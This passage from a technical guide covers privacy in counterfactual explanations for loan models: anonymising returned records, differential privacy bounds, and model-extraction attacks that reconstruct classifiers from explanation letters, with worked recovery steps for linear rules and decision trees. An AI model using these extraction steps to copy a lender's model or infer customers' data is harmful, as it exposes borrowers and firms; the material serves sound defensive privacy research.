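3. Widen the identifying details to cover both women, which gives "aged 24 to 27, female, Antwerp". Leave Fiona's salary and relationship status as they are.
4. Count again. Fiona, Gina and Ingrid all fit, so the search can stop. Otherwise, add another neighbour.
5. Add or remove single values, and keep any change that improves the explanation while at least three people still fit.
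6. Repeat the whole procedure a few times and keep the best result.

Lisa would now read that she needs to be three to six years older, live in Antwerp and earn $60,000. This advice is harder to link to Fiona, but it may no longer be true. The model approves a woman with that city and income at 24 or 25 but refuses her at 26 or 27. Goethals and colleagues introduced pureness to measure this problem. It is the share of value combinations in the range that get the wanted outcome, which for Lisa's letter is 2/4, or 0.5. Real ranges can contain too many combinations to check, so the researchers tested a random 100 for each explanation.

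The same thing can happen with the two-feature loan model. At an income of £30,000, "savings of £3,000 to £5,000" has a pureness of 0.5, because approval starts at £4,000. The letter is worse for the applicant than this figure suggests, because she would naturally save only £3,000 and be refused again. Where people can choose which point in the range to aim for, the lender should check the easiest point as well as the average.

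A wider range can be purer than a narrow one. Suppose the lender treats savings as an identifying detail and wants to hide past customer C's savings of £4,500 by grouping C with one other customer. The other approved customers are D, with savings of £9,000, and E, with £3,000. Grouping C with E gives a range of £3,000 to £4,500. Only one of the two recorded values, £4,500, would get our applicant a loan, so the pureness is 0.5. Grouping C with D gives a range of £4,500 to £9,000, which has a pureness of 1 but is three times as wide.

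CF-K must balance pureness against this loss of precision. Goethals measures the loss with the normalised certainty penalty. For a number, the penalty is the width of the explanation's range divided by the width of the full range in the data. For a category such as city, it is the share of possible values that the explanation includes. An exact value scores zero. The explanation's overall penalty is the average across its identifying details. Savings in the data run from £500 to £9,000, so the range with E scores 18% and the range with D scores 53%.

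### What the blurring costs

Goethals tested CF-K on six data sets about incomes, credit, health and family planning. In each case, NICE returned whole records to explain the decisions of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. For comparison, Mondrian, an established algorithm, made the entire data set k-anonymous, and the counterfactuals then came from the anonymized data. The table gives the averages for k = 10.

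| Data set | People with unique identifying details | Loss of precision, CF-K / Mondrian | Pureness, CF-K / Mondrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 3% | 0.6% / 16.0% | 99.8% / 90.3% |
| CMC (contraception) | 4% | 3.8% / 7.1% | 93.2% / 69.2% |
| German (credit) | 84% | 21.4% / 59.6% | 98.5% / 90.5% |
| Heart (disease) | 5% | 2.8% / 53.0% | 100% / 100% |
| Hospital (costs) | 6% | 3.4% / 26.0% | 91.4% / 63.8% |
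| Informs (incomes) | 76% | 10.0% / 36.3% | 85.3% / 72.4% |

CF-K lost less precision than Mondrian on every data set, and its explanations were at least as pure. This makes sense because CF-K blurs only the records it returns and can check them against the model. The size of its advantage is less certain because, according to the thesis, Mondrian's explanations came from the test set, which was two-thirds the size of the training set that CF-K used. A smaller set needs wider ranges to form groups of ten, which would have put Mondrian at a disadvantage.

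How much blurring identifying details into ranges harms applicants depends on how many such details there are and how much the model relies on them. In the German data, Goethals treated eight features as identifying, including job, housing and length of residence. Most people's combinations were unique, so the ranges had to be much wider than in the Adult data. In the Heart data, only age and sex were identifying, and blurring them did no harm because the model hardly used them. A lender whose model relies heavily on age and town should expect lower pureness.

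Stronger protection also made the explanations vaguer. On the German data, raising k from 5 to 20 increased the loss of precision from 15% to 27%. On five of the six data sets, explanations for the minority group lost more precision than those for the majority, because there were fewer similar people to group them with. Pureness did not differ between the groups.

Blurring can even help the applicant when the range is 100% pure. Goethals compares telling an applicant that a teacher would have got the loan with saying that a teacher or a nurse would have. If both are true, the second explanation better protects the person behind the record and gives the applicant another option. Few other changes make a counterfactual both more protective and more informative. However, a range that appears 100% pure in a sample of 100 combinations may still contain a few that would be refused.

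### Generalising before the search

CF-K finds an exact record and then makes its values less precise. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (Vo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces L2C, which makes values less precise from the start by sorting each numerical feature into at most four buckets, with roughly equal numbers of people in each. One neural network learns how likely each bucket or category should be in a counterfactual for a given applicant, and a second learns which features to change. Training rewards the networks for reaching the wanted outcome and penalises them for changing many features. L2C then samples as many counterfactuals as the user wants.

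L2C reports the midpoint of a bucket instead of anyone's value. Suppose the lender's savings buckets are each £2,000 wide, starting from zero. Their midpoints are £1,000, £3,000, £5,000 and £7,000, and £5,000 is the lowest that would get our applicant a loan. She would save £1,000 more than necessary, but the figure would match another customer's balance only by coincidence.

Vo and colleagues measured linkage by generating 100 counterfactuals per person and comparing them with a second data set that an attacker might have. On German credit data, 23.7% of the counterfactuals from DiCE's random search matched exactly one record in the second set. For L2C, the figure was 0.2%, even when the attacker knew its buckets. On the Adult data set, the figures were 3.3% for DiCE and zero for L2C.

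The comparison doesn't show that L2C is safer than every alternative. Two other methods, a genetic search in DiCE and one called COPA, produced no matches, but the researchers reasonably marked those results as not applicable because an absence of matches doesn't prove an absence of risk. The same caution applies to L2C's near-zero scores. The matches for DiCE's random search are also hard to interpret. The search left 88% of features unchanged on the German data, and the second data set was another version of the same data, so some of the matches may have been the applicants themselves rather than other people.

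L2C's protection makes its counterfactuals harder to read. On the German data, they changed 39% of the features on average, compared with 12% for DiCE's random search. All counterfactuals from both methods were valid.

Vo and colleagues also tested anonymising other methods' counterfactuals after generating them. From each set of 100, they removed every counterfactual whose identifying details matched no other in the set. This usually protected sensitive details better but left far fewer valid counterfactuals. They present this as a test of the idea behind CF-K, but CF-K widens a counterfactual until enough real people fit it, instead of deleting it when no other generated profile matches. The heavy losses are therefore evidence against deletion and don't contradict the high pureness that Goethals found.

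The deletion test also shows why it matters which people the firm counts. Even after the removals, many counterfactuals from DiCE and another method, MCCE, still matched exactly one record in the attacker's data. If only one real customer fits two identical generated profiles, the duplication doesn't protect her.

### When a group shares the secret

k-anonymity gives little protection when the people in a group share the private detail. In the three-person group from the loan table, an attacker who guesses a salary of $60,000 is right about Fiona and Ingrid and wrong only about Gina. Vo and colleagues found that this problem was common on the German data. Only 15% of the groups produced by DiCE's genetic search had a single member, but in at least 90% of the groups everyone had the same value for a given sensitive detail.

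Background knowledge shrinks the group further. Lisa's blurred letter describes an unmarried person who earns $60,000. An attacker who knows that Gina is married can rule her out. If the attacker also knows that the lender refused Ingrid, only Fiona is left, because the generator returns only approved records. Ingrid should not have counted towards the three. Vo and colleagues treated the model's decision as an identifying detail when they measured risk, which would exclude her.

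Attackers can also combine letters. Suppose the generator returns Gina's record to two applicants, and CF-K blurs it differently each time. The first letter describes a woman of 24 to 27 in Antwerp, and the second a woman of 27 to 50 in Antwerp or Brussels. Three customers fit each description, but only Gina fits both. The matching private details, $80,000 and married, suggest the two letters come from the same record. The lender could prevent this by blurring each record once and reusing the result.

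All of this assumes the lender knows which details outsiders can find. Vo and colleagues cite Netflix, which published subscribers' film ratings without names. Researchers then showed that the ratings and dates for a few films could single out a subscriber's record, and that a public film database could help link that record to a person. A lender could make the same mistake by leaving job title off its list of identifying details.

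Researchers have proposed stricter rules for cases where everyone in a group has the same private detail. Under l-diversity, every group must contain at least l different values of that detail. This rules out a group in which everyone earns $60,000, but not one in which nine out of ten do. Under t-closeness, the distribution of salaries in a group must also be close to that of the whole data set, which limits how much an attacker learns from knowing that someone belongs to the group. Differential privacy doesn't require assumptions about what the attacker already knows.

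Goethals expects the first two rules to be awkward to apply to counterfactuals, because every feature that isn't identifying counts as private. To satisfy l-diversity, Lisa's letter might have to list a salary of "$60,000 or $80,000" and several relationship statuses, and each addition could lower its pureness. The rules also conflict directly with pureness if the decision itself is sensitive, because a pure explanation requires everyone in the range to get the same decision, while l-diversity would require different ones.

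A lender can avoid most of these difficulties by not returning stored records. Goethals defends their use because real cases make more plausible counterfactuals, but CF-K preserves much of that advantage. On the German data with k = 10, its counterfactuals averaged 1.22 units from the nearest real record, compared with 2.48 for the version of NICE that copies values to achieve plausibility. There is little evidence that this closeness helps applicants, though, and people did better without it in the alien-feeding game. For the two-feature loan model, a search finds the £4,000 threshold using only the classifier and no customer records. The lender should still check such letters for matches with real customers, because a search that favours realistic profiles can produce a customer's details without copying them.

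## Measuring and limiting what counterfactuals reveal about the model

A generator that searches only the classifier can keep customers' records out of the letters, but each letter still gives a point on or near the decision boundary. Someone who collects enough of these points can build a copy of the model. The number of letters needed depends on the form of the model, the distance measure and how exact the figures are. In the worst case, as with the two-feature loan model, one letter is enough.

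### One letter and a linear rule

A linear model approves an application when

w · x ≥ b,

where x lists the applicant's features, w lists the weights, and w · x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. A refused applicant falls short by b − w · x. Moving in the direction of w raises the score fastest for each unit of straight-line distance, so the nearest approved point is

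x′ = x + [(b − w · x) / ‖w‖²] · w,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the loan model, w is (3, 4), b is 25, and the applicant at (3, 1) falls short by 12. The step is 12/25 times (3, 4), or (1.44, 1.92), and it takes her to (4.44, 2.92).

An attacker can run this calculation backwards. The step is proportional to the weights, so the attacker can use it in their place. The reported point lies on the boundary, so its score under these substitute weights is the threshold: 1.44 · 4.44 + 1.92 · 2.92 = 12. The rule "1.44 · income + 1.92 · savings ≥ 12" makes the same decisions as the lender's, and multiplying it by 25/12 recovers the lender's weights, 3 and 4, and its threshold, 25. The same steps would work with 200 features.

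The attacker does need to know the distance measure. Suppose the lender divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation among its five past customers, which was £10,000 for income and £1,500 for savings. The nearest point is then an income of £38,000 and savings of £3,400. An attacker who assumed ordinary straight-line distance would infer weights in the ratio 1 to 3 instead of 3 to 4. Knowing the two deviations would let the attacker correct for them, and a rival lender could estimate them from its own customers.

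A sparse letter reveals less. "Savings of £4,000 would have been enough" gives one boundary point, (3, 4). It also implies that a unit of savings counts for at least as much as a unit of income, because otherwise the generator would have suggested a raise. Many rules fit these facts, including "savings of at least £4,000" and "income plus savings of at least 7 units". These two rules disagree about a person with an income of £60,000 and savings of £2,000, and the letter doesn't contain enough information to tell which is right.

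### Other distances and robust counterfactuals

In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove how far these two cases generalise. One exact counterfactual determines a linear rule under any smooth distance measure, such as straight-line distance. For measures with corners, such as summed distance or one that counts only the largest single change, p + 1 counterfactuals are enough for a model with p features. The proofs also cover logistic regression, which many lenders use, because its boundary is linear too.

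The extra letters are necessary because minimising summed distance moves every applicant in the same direction, which in the loan model is towards more savings. Applicants with an income of £30,000 and savings of £1,000, £2,000 or £3,000 would all be told they need £4,000 in savings, so the second and third letters would reveal nothing new. The attacker uses the first letter to learn the direction, then chooses applications that can't receive the same answer. For two features the bound is three letters, although two well-chosen ones are enough.

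The table compares these bounds with what an attacker could do using decisions alone. Its first row assumes that finding one boundary point to the nearest pound by repeated halving takes 14 applications and that the attacker needs one point per feature.

| What the lender returns | Two features | 23 features |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 28 applications | 322 applications |
| Exact counterfactuals, summed distance | 3 letters | 24 letters |
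| Exact counterfactuals, straight-line distance | 1 letter | 1 letter |

The letters save the attacker a great deal of work, but the lender's choice of a simple model already exposes it to the rival in its threat statement. That rival can submit 500 applications, so it could copy a linear model with 23 features even if the lender sent no letters.

Otto and colleagues also study robust counterfactuals, but by robust they mean that the counterfactual stays valid if the applicant's own figures turn out slightly different, whereas Kyaw and colleagues guarded against changes in the model. For the loan applicant's counterfactual to withstand any error of up to half a unit, the nearest point moves half a unit further along the same path, to (4.74, 3.32). Otto and colleagues find that an attacker then has to know the decision for each application as well as its counterfactual. They count this as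 doubling the queries and conclude that robustness adds a layer of privacy.

The lender doesn't have this extra layer because it sends letters only to people it has refused, so the attacker always knows the decision. The result also assumes that the attacker knows the size of the safety margin. An attacker who didn't know it would still learn the weights from one straight-line letter, but would misplace the boundary by the width of the margin and need a few more applications to find it.

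These proofs assume exact answers, continuous features and no limits on what may change, but real letters often break all three assumptions. Suppose the lender also uses age and length of residence but never suggests changing them. A straight-line letter would show the relative weights of income and savings but nothing about the other two features. Each further letter adds one equation, so three letters to people of different ages and lengths of residence would be enough to work out the remaining weights. Leaving out advice that applicants can't follow therefore helps them and also slows an attacker slightly.

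### Copies trained on counterfactuals

Most lenders' models aren't linear, and the first attacks on such models didn't attempt exact recovery. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained a copy instead. Their attacker sends applications, records each decision and counterfactual, and uses both the application and its counterfactual as labelled examples for training the copy. The targets were small neural networks trained on Adult, COMPAS and a set of Taiwanese credit-card records, and DiCE generated the counterfactuals.

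With 1,000 queries on the Adult dataset, the copy's fidelity was about 94% when the attacker had real records from the same population, about 93% when the attacker knew only each feature's separate distribution, and about 84% to 86% when the attacker knew nothing and drew values at random. Knowing the network's design gave no clear advantage.

For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on 8,059 decisions without counterfactuals, and it reached only 81%. This baseline probably failed to learn. Its accuracy was 76.06%, about what it would have scored by predicting that everyone earns $50,000 or less, which is true of about 76% of the people in the Adult dataset. Similarly, the credit-card baseline had an accuracy of 77.86% on data in which about 78% of people did not default. The experiments show that counterfactuals are enough to build a good copy, but they give little idea of how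 much worse an attacker would do without them.

These attackers received a counterfactual for every application, approved or refused. A lender that explains only refusals gives out a lopsided sample. Suppose an attacker has one refused application with savings of £1,000 and its counterfactual at £4,000. If training places the copy's boundary midway between them, at £2,500, the copy approves people whom the lender would refuse. This bias would be expensive for a rival that used the copy to decide whom to lend to.

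In DualCF, a method from 2022, the attacker removes the bias by requesting a counterfactual of the counterfactual. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this gives the attacker points on both sides of the boundary. The lender wouldn't answer the second request, because the first counterfactual describes an approved person. But the attacker could get the missing refusal by applying with savings of £3,999. Explaining only refusals therefore gives the lender little lasting protection.

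Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) instead use the fact that a nearest counterfactual lies on the boundary, which makes it more informative than an ordinary approved case. The shortest straight line to the boundary meets it at a right angle, even where the boundary curves, so each letter based on straight-line distance reveals the boundary's direction at that point. If the boundary curves in only one direction, flat faces derived from enough letters can closely approximate the region it encloses.

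### Exact recovery of trees and forests

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its boundary consists of straight edges parallel to the axes. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) use this structure to recover trees and random forests exactly. Their attack needs a service that finds the nearest counterfactual inside any box of feature values the attacker chooses, or reports that the box contains none.

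Suppose a lender approves people who have savings of at least £4,000 and an income of at least £20,000. The attacker starts with a box covering incomes up to £100,000 and savings up to £10,000, and requests a counterfactual for its centre. The centre is approved, and the nearest refusal has savings just under £4,000, so the attacker divides the box there. In the lower part, the centre is refused and the service finds no approval, so the attacker knows that every case there is refused. In the upper part, the centre is approved and the nearest refusal has an income just under £20,000. The attacker divides again, and the service finds no counterfactual in either of the remaining pieces. After five requests, the attacker has reproduced the whole tree and can prove that nothing is missing.

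Khouna and colleagues' attack is guaranteed to copy the tree perfectly, but it can need a very large number of requests. They compare it with an imaginary attacker who already knows the tree and only has to confirm it. With ten features and three thresholds on each, that attacker could need as few as 61 requests, while the real attack could need more than two million on the same tree. They also prove that no attack that keeps dividing boxes in this way has a better worst case.

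In practice, the attack needed far fewer requests. On COMPAS, it recovered random forests of 5 to 100 trees with an average of 74 to 148 requests, depending on the forest. The largest of these forests had about 9,000 nodes. A forest with ten times as many nodes needed only about 2.4 times as many requests. The two attacks that train copies had 3,000 requests each and reached 98% to 100% fidelity.

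That growth rate probably makes the attack look better than it is. The experiments on forests used only COMPAS, reduced to five features, three of them yes-or-no questions. Such data allow few distinct combinations of answers, so even a huge forest can express only a fairly simple rule. For single trees, the attack's advantage over an older exact attack was smaller on the data sets with the most features.

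In the experiments, exact counterfactuals helped only the attack designed to use their exactness. The attacks that merely train a copy of the model mostly did better with DiCE's approximate counterfactuals than with the nearest ones. The approximate points were more varied, and many lay further from the boundary.

*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that few real services accept requests confined to a box, meaning a set range for each feature. The attack also needs counterfactuals for approved people, which the lender doesn't send. But a tool that lets applicants set the largest change they would accept in each feature comes close to providing what the attack needs, and such limits were among the most promising ways to make advice useful. The lender can reduce the risk by offering the tool only to refused applicants and by not promising the nearest counterfactual.

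### What explanations add on tabular data

Magara and colleagues ask how much of an attack's success comes from the explanations. They examine AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack that uses two popular kinds of explanation, SHAP and LIME. SHAP scores how much each feature contributed to a decision. LIME sorts each numerical feature into ranges, then fits a simple model around one person's record. AUTOLYCUS changes the features that the explanation ranks highest, and with LIME it also uses the edges of the ranges to choose the next values to try.

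The researchers tested both kinds of information on six data sets and five types of model, usually with 1,000 queries. The table shows the average fidelity of the copies.

| Attack | Explanations used | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Original search, features chosen at random | None | 68.8% |
| Original search | LIME rankings | 69.6% |
| Original search (AUTOLYCUS) | LIME rankings and range edges | 76.3% |
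| Original search, features chosen at random, attacker's own range edges | None | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | None | 80.1% |

The rankings hardly helped the attacker. The range edges helped by as much as 41 percentage points in one case, but by default LIME takes them from the quartiles of its background data, so they describe the population and not the model. An attacker with a few records from the same population can calculate similar edges, and in some tests one record per class was enough. The service's edges were clearly better, by about five points, only when the attacker's data left out most of the classes.

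CUTPURSE adds a wider choice of starting points and a search between applications that received different decisions. It beat the attack that used explanations without requesting any itself. Explanations seem to add 7.5 points of fidelity when that attack is compared with the weakest baseline in the table, but they add nothing when it is compared with a well-prepared attack such as CUTPURSE.

This finding doesn't transfer directly to counterfactuals. A counterfactual locates the model's boundary, which outside data can't reveal. The model's decisions can reveal it, however, and CUTPURSE needs only eight queries for each boundary search. An exact letter may therefore reveal roughly as much as eight to 14 well-chosen decisions, at least when the attacker already has an approved and a refused case to search between. CUTPURSE also relies on information the lender doesn't provide, since the services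 it attacked returned probabilities and the attacker knew the type of model. It did worse than AUTOLYCUS on categorical data.

The results also show that testing a defence against only one attack can overstate its protection. Withholding the range edges cut AUTOLYCUS's fidelity from 80% to 40% on one model, but CUTPURSE reached 92% on the same model without the edges.

### Drawing a fidelity curve

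The lender can measure how much its counterfactuals reveal by trying to copy its own model and plotting the copy's fidelity against the number of queries. A single figure such as "93% fidelity" doesn't show how quickly the copy improved. If a letter contains several counterfactuals, the lender should also plot fidelity against the total number of counterfactuals.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs the tester uses. Suppose an attacker has seen only the letter about £4,000 and copies the loan model as "approve anyone with savings of at least £4,000". If real applicants' incomes are spread evenly between £25,000 and £35,000, and their savings between zero and £10,000, this copy agrees with the lender on 98% of them. If the test inputs instead cover incomes from zero to £80,000, it agrees on only 84%.

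The first figure measures the threat from a rival that serves the same customers. The second is the better test of whether someone has recovered the rule, because it includes unusual people who may be missing from a test set. Khouna and colleagues measured both kinds of fidelity and found similar trends, but the loan example shows that a lender can't rely on that similarity. The example also shows that sparsity is a limited defence, since one sparse letter can be enough to predict most decisions about similar people.

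Each curve needs a baseline, because a copy that approved everyone would score 60% on the first group and about 68% on the second. Fidelity just above those figures doesn't show that an attacker has learned anything about the model. To measure how much the counterfactuals add to the leakage, the lender also needs the curve for an attacker who sees only decisions and uses binary search to locate the boundary.

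Magara and colleagues avoid two other ways of getting a misleading result. AUTOLYCUS's evaluation trained several copies and reported the one that agreed best with the target on the test data. A real attacker would need more queries to identify that copy, so Magara and colleagues report the average. They also retrain the target on ten different splits of the data, because a single trained model may be unusually easy or hard to copy. Small test sets also add noise. Magara and colleagues' breast-cancer test set has 85 records, so a single disagreement changes fidelity by 1.2 percentage points.

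### Fewer and sparser answers

The lender can reveal less without adding noise to its answers. The easiest way is to change how it measures distance. Moving from straight-line to summed distance raises the number of letters needed to determine a linear model from one to p + 1. Summed distance also gives the applicant a shorter list of changes, so it is a rare choice that makes an explanation both more protective and easier to use. However, it only delays an attacker who can send a few dozen applications.

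Aïvodji and colleagues found that fidelity rose when each query returned three, five or seven counterfactuals instead of one. It also tended to rise when they set DiCE to produce closer and more varied counterfactuals, which researchers usually consider better. But an applicant who is told only to increase her savings learns nothing useful if she can't save. The lender could ask which feature she would prefer to change and then send one counterfactual for it. Anyone could ask again and name another feature, so the lender would have to count each answer separately.

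### Consistent answers to similar queries

DiCE can return different counterfactuals each time it runs, so an attacker can collect new points by repeating the same application. The lender can prevent this without disadvantaging the applicant by storing its first answer and reusing it for repeat applications. An attacker could still get new counterfactuals by changing the income by £1, so the lender also needs to give similar applications the same answer.

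*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents a method of this kind, called Faithful Defense, for models made of if-then rules. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. Quoting that rule would reveal the decision for the whole group. Faithful Defense adds other conditions that are true of the applicant, producing an explanation such as "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". It chooses the additions that make the explanation cover as few people in the training data as possible, within a maximum length. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the method reuses it, so an attacker learns nothing new from it.

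Zhong and colleagues call such an explanation completely faithful, because everyone who meets both conditions is refused. They argue that the lender could have split its rule by age beforehand without changing any decisions. But the applicant would reasonably conclude that her age counted against her, although the model never used it. In the EU, this is hard to reconcile with her right to know which of her data the lender used. It could also make an innocent lender look guilty of age discrimination.

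Reusing answers would suit counterfactuals better than the added conditions would. The lender could tell everyone earning at least £30,000 but less than £40,000 that they need £4,000 in savings, the figure for the bottom of the band. That figure is valid for all of them, but someone on £39,000 needs only £3,325 and would save £675 too much. The figure for the next band would be £3,250, so someone on £40,000 would be told to save £750 less than someone on £39,000.

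For a model with a curved boundary, this limits an attacker to one boundary point per band, however many applications they send. It fails for the loan model because an attacker who knows how the lender sets its figures can treat £4,000 as exact at £30,000 and £3,250 as exact at £40,000, and these two points determine the line.

### Query caps and many accounts

A cap on the number of explanations per person works best against attacks that need thousands of answers. It does not protect a linear model explained with straight-line distance, because the first letter reveals the rule. Even when an attack needs more letters, the cap depends on whether the lender can tell people apart. If the rival with 20 identities gets five letters under each, it has 100 letters, four times as many as it needs for a linear model with 23 features and summed distance.

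Looking for suspicious query patterns instead would probably have missed the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues. Its queries don't depend on earlier answers, so the attacker can prepare them all in advance and divide them among accounts.

Caps also affect honest applicants, who may want to try a smaller loan, correct a mistake or compare two plans for the coming year. In the EU, a lender can't easily cap explanations of real refusals, because each automated decision brings its own right to an explanation. A cap is better suited to a tool for trying out invented figures, which the law doesn't require lenders to offer.

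Checking incomes and savings before sending a letter would protect the model more than a cap, because the attacker could no longer choose the applications freely. But applicants would have to hand over bank statements to get a letter, and an attacker could still gather letters from real applicants. Otto and colleagues show that even cases the attacker didn't choose can reveal other decisions under a linear rule. If the lender refuses a person at (3, 1) and approves one at (5, 3), it must also approve anyone at (7, 5), because that point lies further along the line from the first person to the second.

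### Watermarks

A watermark may help the lender prove that its model was copied, though it doesn't prevent copying. The lender trains its model to give unexpected answers to a few secret inputs, and a copy may learn to give the same answers. If a competitor's service gives them too, the lender has evidence of theft. Applicants are unaffected as long as no real person resembles the secret inputs.

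Aïvodji and colleagues note that watermarking works only if the thief lets others query the copied model. If a rival's staff use the copy privately, the lender can't test it. Simple models are also a problem, because a rule with two weights and an offset has no room for a hidden watermark. Nor does a watermark stop the letting agent, who wants to learn a tenant's income and has no plans to offer loans.

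## Adding differential privacy and checking what the guarantee covers

Query caps and watermarks address model copying, but they don't limit what the letters reveal about the past borrowers whose records trained the model. Differential privacy limits this only if its guarantee covers every step that uses those records, and several published methods leave a step uncovered.

### What a given ε promises

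Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out what differential privacy means for their membership game. If the generator is ε-differentially private, they proved, the attacker's balanced accuracy is at most

½ + (1 − e^−ε)/2.

The proof rests on one inequality. "The attacker names this person as a member" is a possible result of the release, and one record can change its probability by a factor of at most e^ε. So

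TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR.

Balanced accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2. Replacing FPR with its smallest possible value, e^−ε · TPR, and setting TPR to 1 gives the published bound.

This bound is looser than it needs to be. At ε = 1, it allows for an attacker who finds every member and wrongly names 37% of non-members. But the factor e^ε also limits the opposite result, in which the attacker doesn't name the person:

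1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR).

An attacker who never misses a member makes the right-hand side zero, so they would have to name every non-member too. Adding the two inequalities gives

TPR + 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (FPR + 1 − TPR).

The left side is twice the balanced accuracy, and the bracket on the right is two minus that amount. Solving for balanced accuracy gives a limit of e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Published limit on balanced accuracy | Tighter limit | Most members an attacker can find at 1% FPR |
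|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.9998 | 0.9997 | 99.97% |

The differential privacy guarantee is useful at ε = 1, especially at low false-positive rates. At ε = 8 it rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may be much less successful than the guarantee allows.

The limits can be used to disprove a claimed guarantee but not to confirm one, because an attack that stays below them may simply be weak. If an attack reliably found 5% of members at a 1% false positive rate, the release could not have an ε of 1.

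The limit also applies only to what the attacker learns from the private release. In the game, the attacker knows that the lender refused the person, and that decision comes from the model. Suppose an unprotected model classifies all its training records correctly. Of the people in those records, it refuses only those who defaulted, so an attacker who knows that a refused woman repaid her loan can tell that her record was not in the training data. Adding noise to the letter wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need the letter.

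### Where the noise can go

A lender can add noise at four points, which differ in what they protect and in what each further letter costs.

| Where the noise goes | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves out | Cost of further letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records, before anyone uses them | Everything computed from the noisy records | Nothing, as long as no later step returns to the originals | None |
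| Training of the classifier | Decisions, and letters computed from the classifier alone | Any generator that reads stored records | None |
| Training of the generator | What the generator itself learned from the records | What the classifier learned from them | None |
| Each answer | That answer, if the noise covers every step that read the records | The lender's decisions | Each letter adds to ε |

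The usual way to train a classifier privately is to limit how far any single record can move the weights at each training step, then add random noise to the combined update. This normally gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small extra probability, δ, to the privacy limit, such as one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Mochaourab and colleagues that adds the noise to the explained model itself, in that case a support vector machine.

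The last column of the table matters most for a lender that sends many letters. Suppose the curious neighbour submits 101 applications and each letter has an ε of 0.1. The total is 10.1, which is too large for a useful privacy guarantee. More careful accounting can lower the total, but it still grows with every letter. If the lender instead trains the classifier once at ε = 1 and computes every letter from it alone, the total stays at 1.

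The lender must also use the private classifier for its decisions. Suppose private training changes the loan rule's weights from 3 and 4 to 2.9 and 4.2. The lender would then tell the applicant with an income of £30,000 that she needs savings of £3,881. If she saved exactly that amount but the lender still decided with the original rule, it would refuse her again, because that rule requires £4,000.

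### How Yang and colleagues' method works

Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid retraining the classifier, because private training makes it less accurate. Instead, they added noise when training an autoencoder that guides the search for counterfactuals. They used an existing technique called the functional mechanism, which adds the noise to the objective that training minimises.

For example, suppose the lender wants to summarise its five past customers' savings with a single number w, and picks the w with the smallest sum of squared differences from them. With savings in thousands of pounds, that sum is 5w² − 37w plus a constant, and its minimum is at the average, 3.7. The functional mechanism adds random noise to the coefficients. If the noise changed 37 to 33 and left 5 unchanged, the minimum would move to 3.3. The lender could then use 3.3 as often as it liked, because the records influenced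 that number only through the noisy coefficients.

The autoencoder's objective is the squared difference between each record and its rebuilt version. Yang and colleagues write this as a sum of building blocks with coefficients, and add Laplace noise to the coefficients. The scale of Laplace noise is its average distance from zero, and here it is 4(K + 1)/ε, where K is the number of neurons in the largest hidden layer. The method then has three more steps:

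1. Encode the training records and average the codes for each outcome. The average is the outcome's prototype, a typical approved customer in compressed form.
2. To explain a refusal, start from the "approved" prototype and look for a small shift in the code. The search minimises a weighted sum of the classifier's prediction error, the distance from the decoded profile to the applicant, and the size of the shift.
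3. Decode the shifted code and send the result as the counterfactual.

Most methods start from the applicant, but starting from a prototype helps when the user asks about one of many possible outcomes. On handwritten digits, the private method reached the requested digit 72% of the time at ε = 0.025, compared with 41% for C-CHVAE and 20% for DiCE.

When the classifier had two possible outcomes, the method performed about as well as existing ones. On the Adult income data, 91.8% of its counterfactuals changed the classifier's decision at ε = 0.025, compared with 97.2% for DiCE and 94.6% for C-CHVAE. The method's rate rose to 96.8% at ε = 0.75. At the lower ε, the average distance between its counterfactuals and the person's original data was 1.62, compared with 1.32 for DiCE and 1.66 for C-CHVAE.

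### Protection from false explanations

The researchers then trained copies of the classifier on decisions and counterfactuals. The table shows how accurate the copies were when the attacker knew the network's design. The ordinary counterfactuals came from DiCE.

| Data set | No counterfactuals | Ordinary, 2,000 queries | Private, 250 queries | Private, 2,000 queries | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
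| Adult (incomes) | 75.2% | 83.1% | 73.1% | 66.5% | 85.6% |
| HomeCredit (loan repayment) | 70.5% | 76.0% | 71.0% | 66.5% | 77.9% |
| Hospital (readmissions) | 61.0% | 67.0% | 61.3% | 56.4% | 70.1% |

The private counterfactuals made the attacker's copies of the model worse, and the copies got even worse as the attacker collected more counterfactuals. On the Adult dataset, the copy scored 66.5%, well below the 76% it would get by predicting that everybody earns $50,000 or less.

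These copies were worse than those an attacker could make without counterfactuals, so the noise must have made the counterfactuals misleading, not just less informative. In one example from the paper, the method was supposed to change a handwritten 9 into a 5, but it returned an image labelled 5 that the model classifies as a 4. Yang and colleagues count this as a success because it blurs the decision boundary for adversaries, but it also gives a false explanation to the person who asked for one. In lending, the equivalent is a letter that gives an applicant a savings figure at which the lender would still refuse the loan.

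An attacker can also get around this kind of protection. They can discard the counterfactuals and train on the decisions alone, which gave 75.2% on Adult. Or they can submit each counterfactual as a new application and correct its label to match the classifier's real decision, which takes one extra query per counterfactual. Neither method helps an honest applicant who has already saved for a year because the counterfactual in their letter was false.

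The results of the paper's membership attacks are also weak evidence of protection. The attacks ran on the copied models and didn't use the distance between a person and their counterfactual. On four of the six data sets, they barely worked even against ordinary counterfactuals.

### Gaps in the proof

Yang and colleagues argue that if the prototypes are ε-differentially private, the counterfactuals are too, because every later step is post-processing. This reasoning is sound, but the guarantee has other problems.

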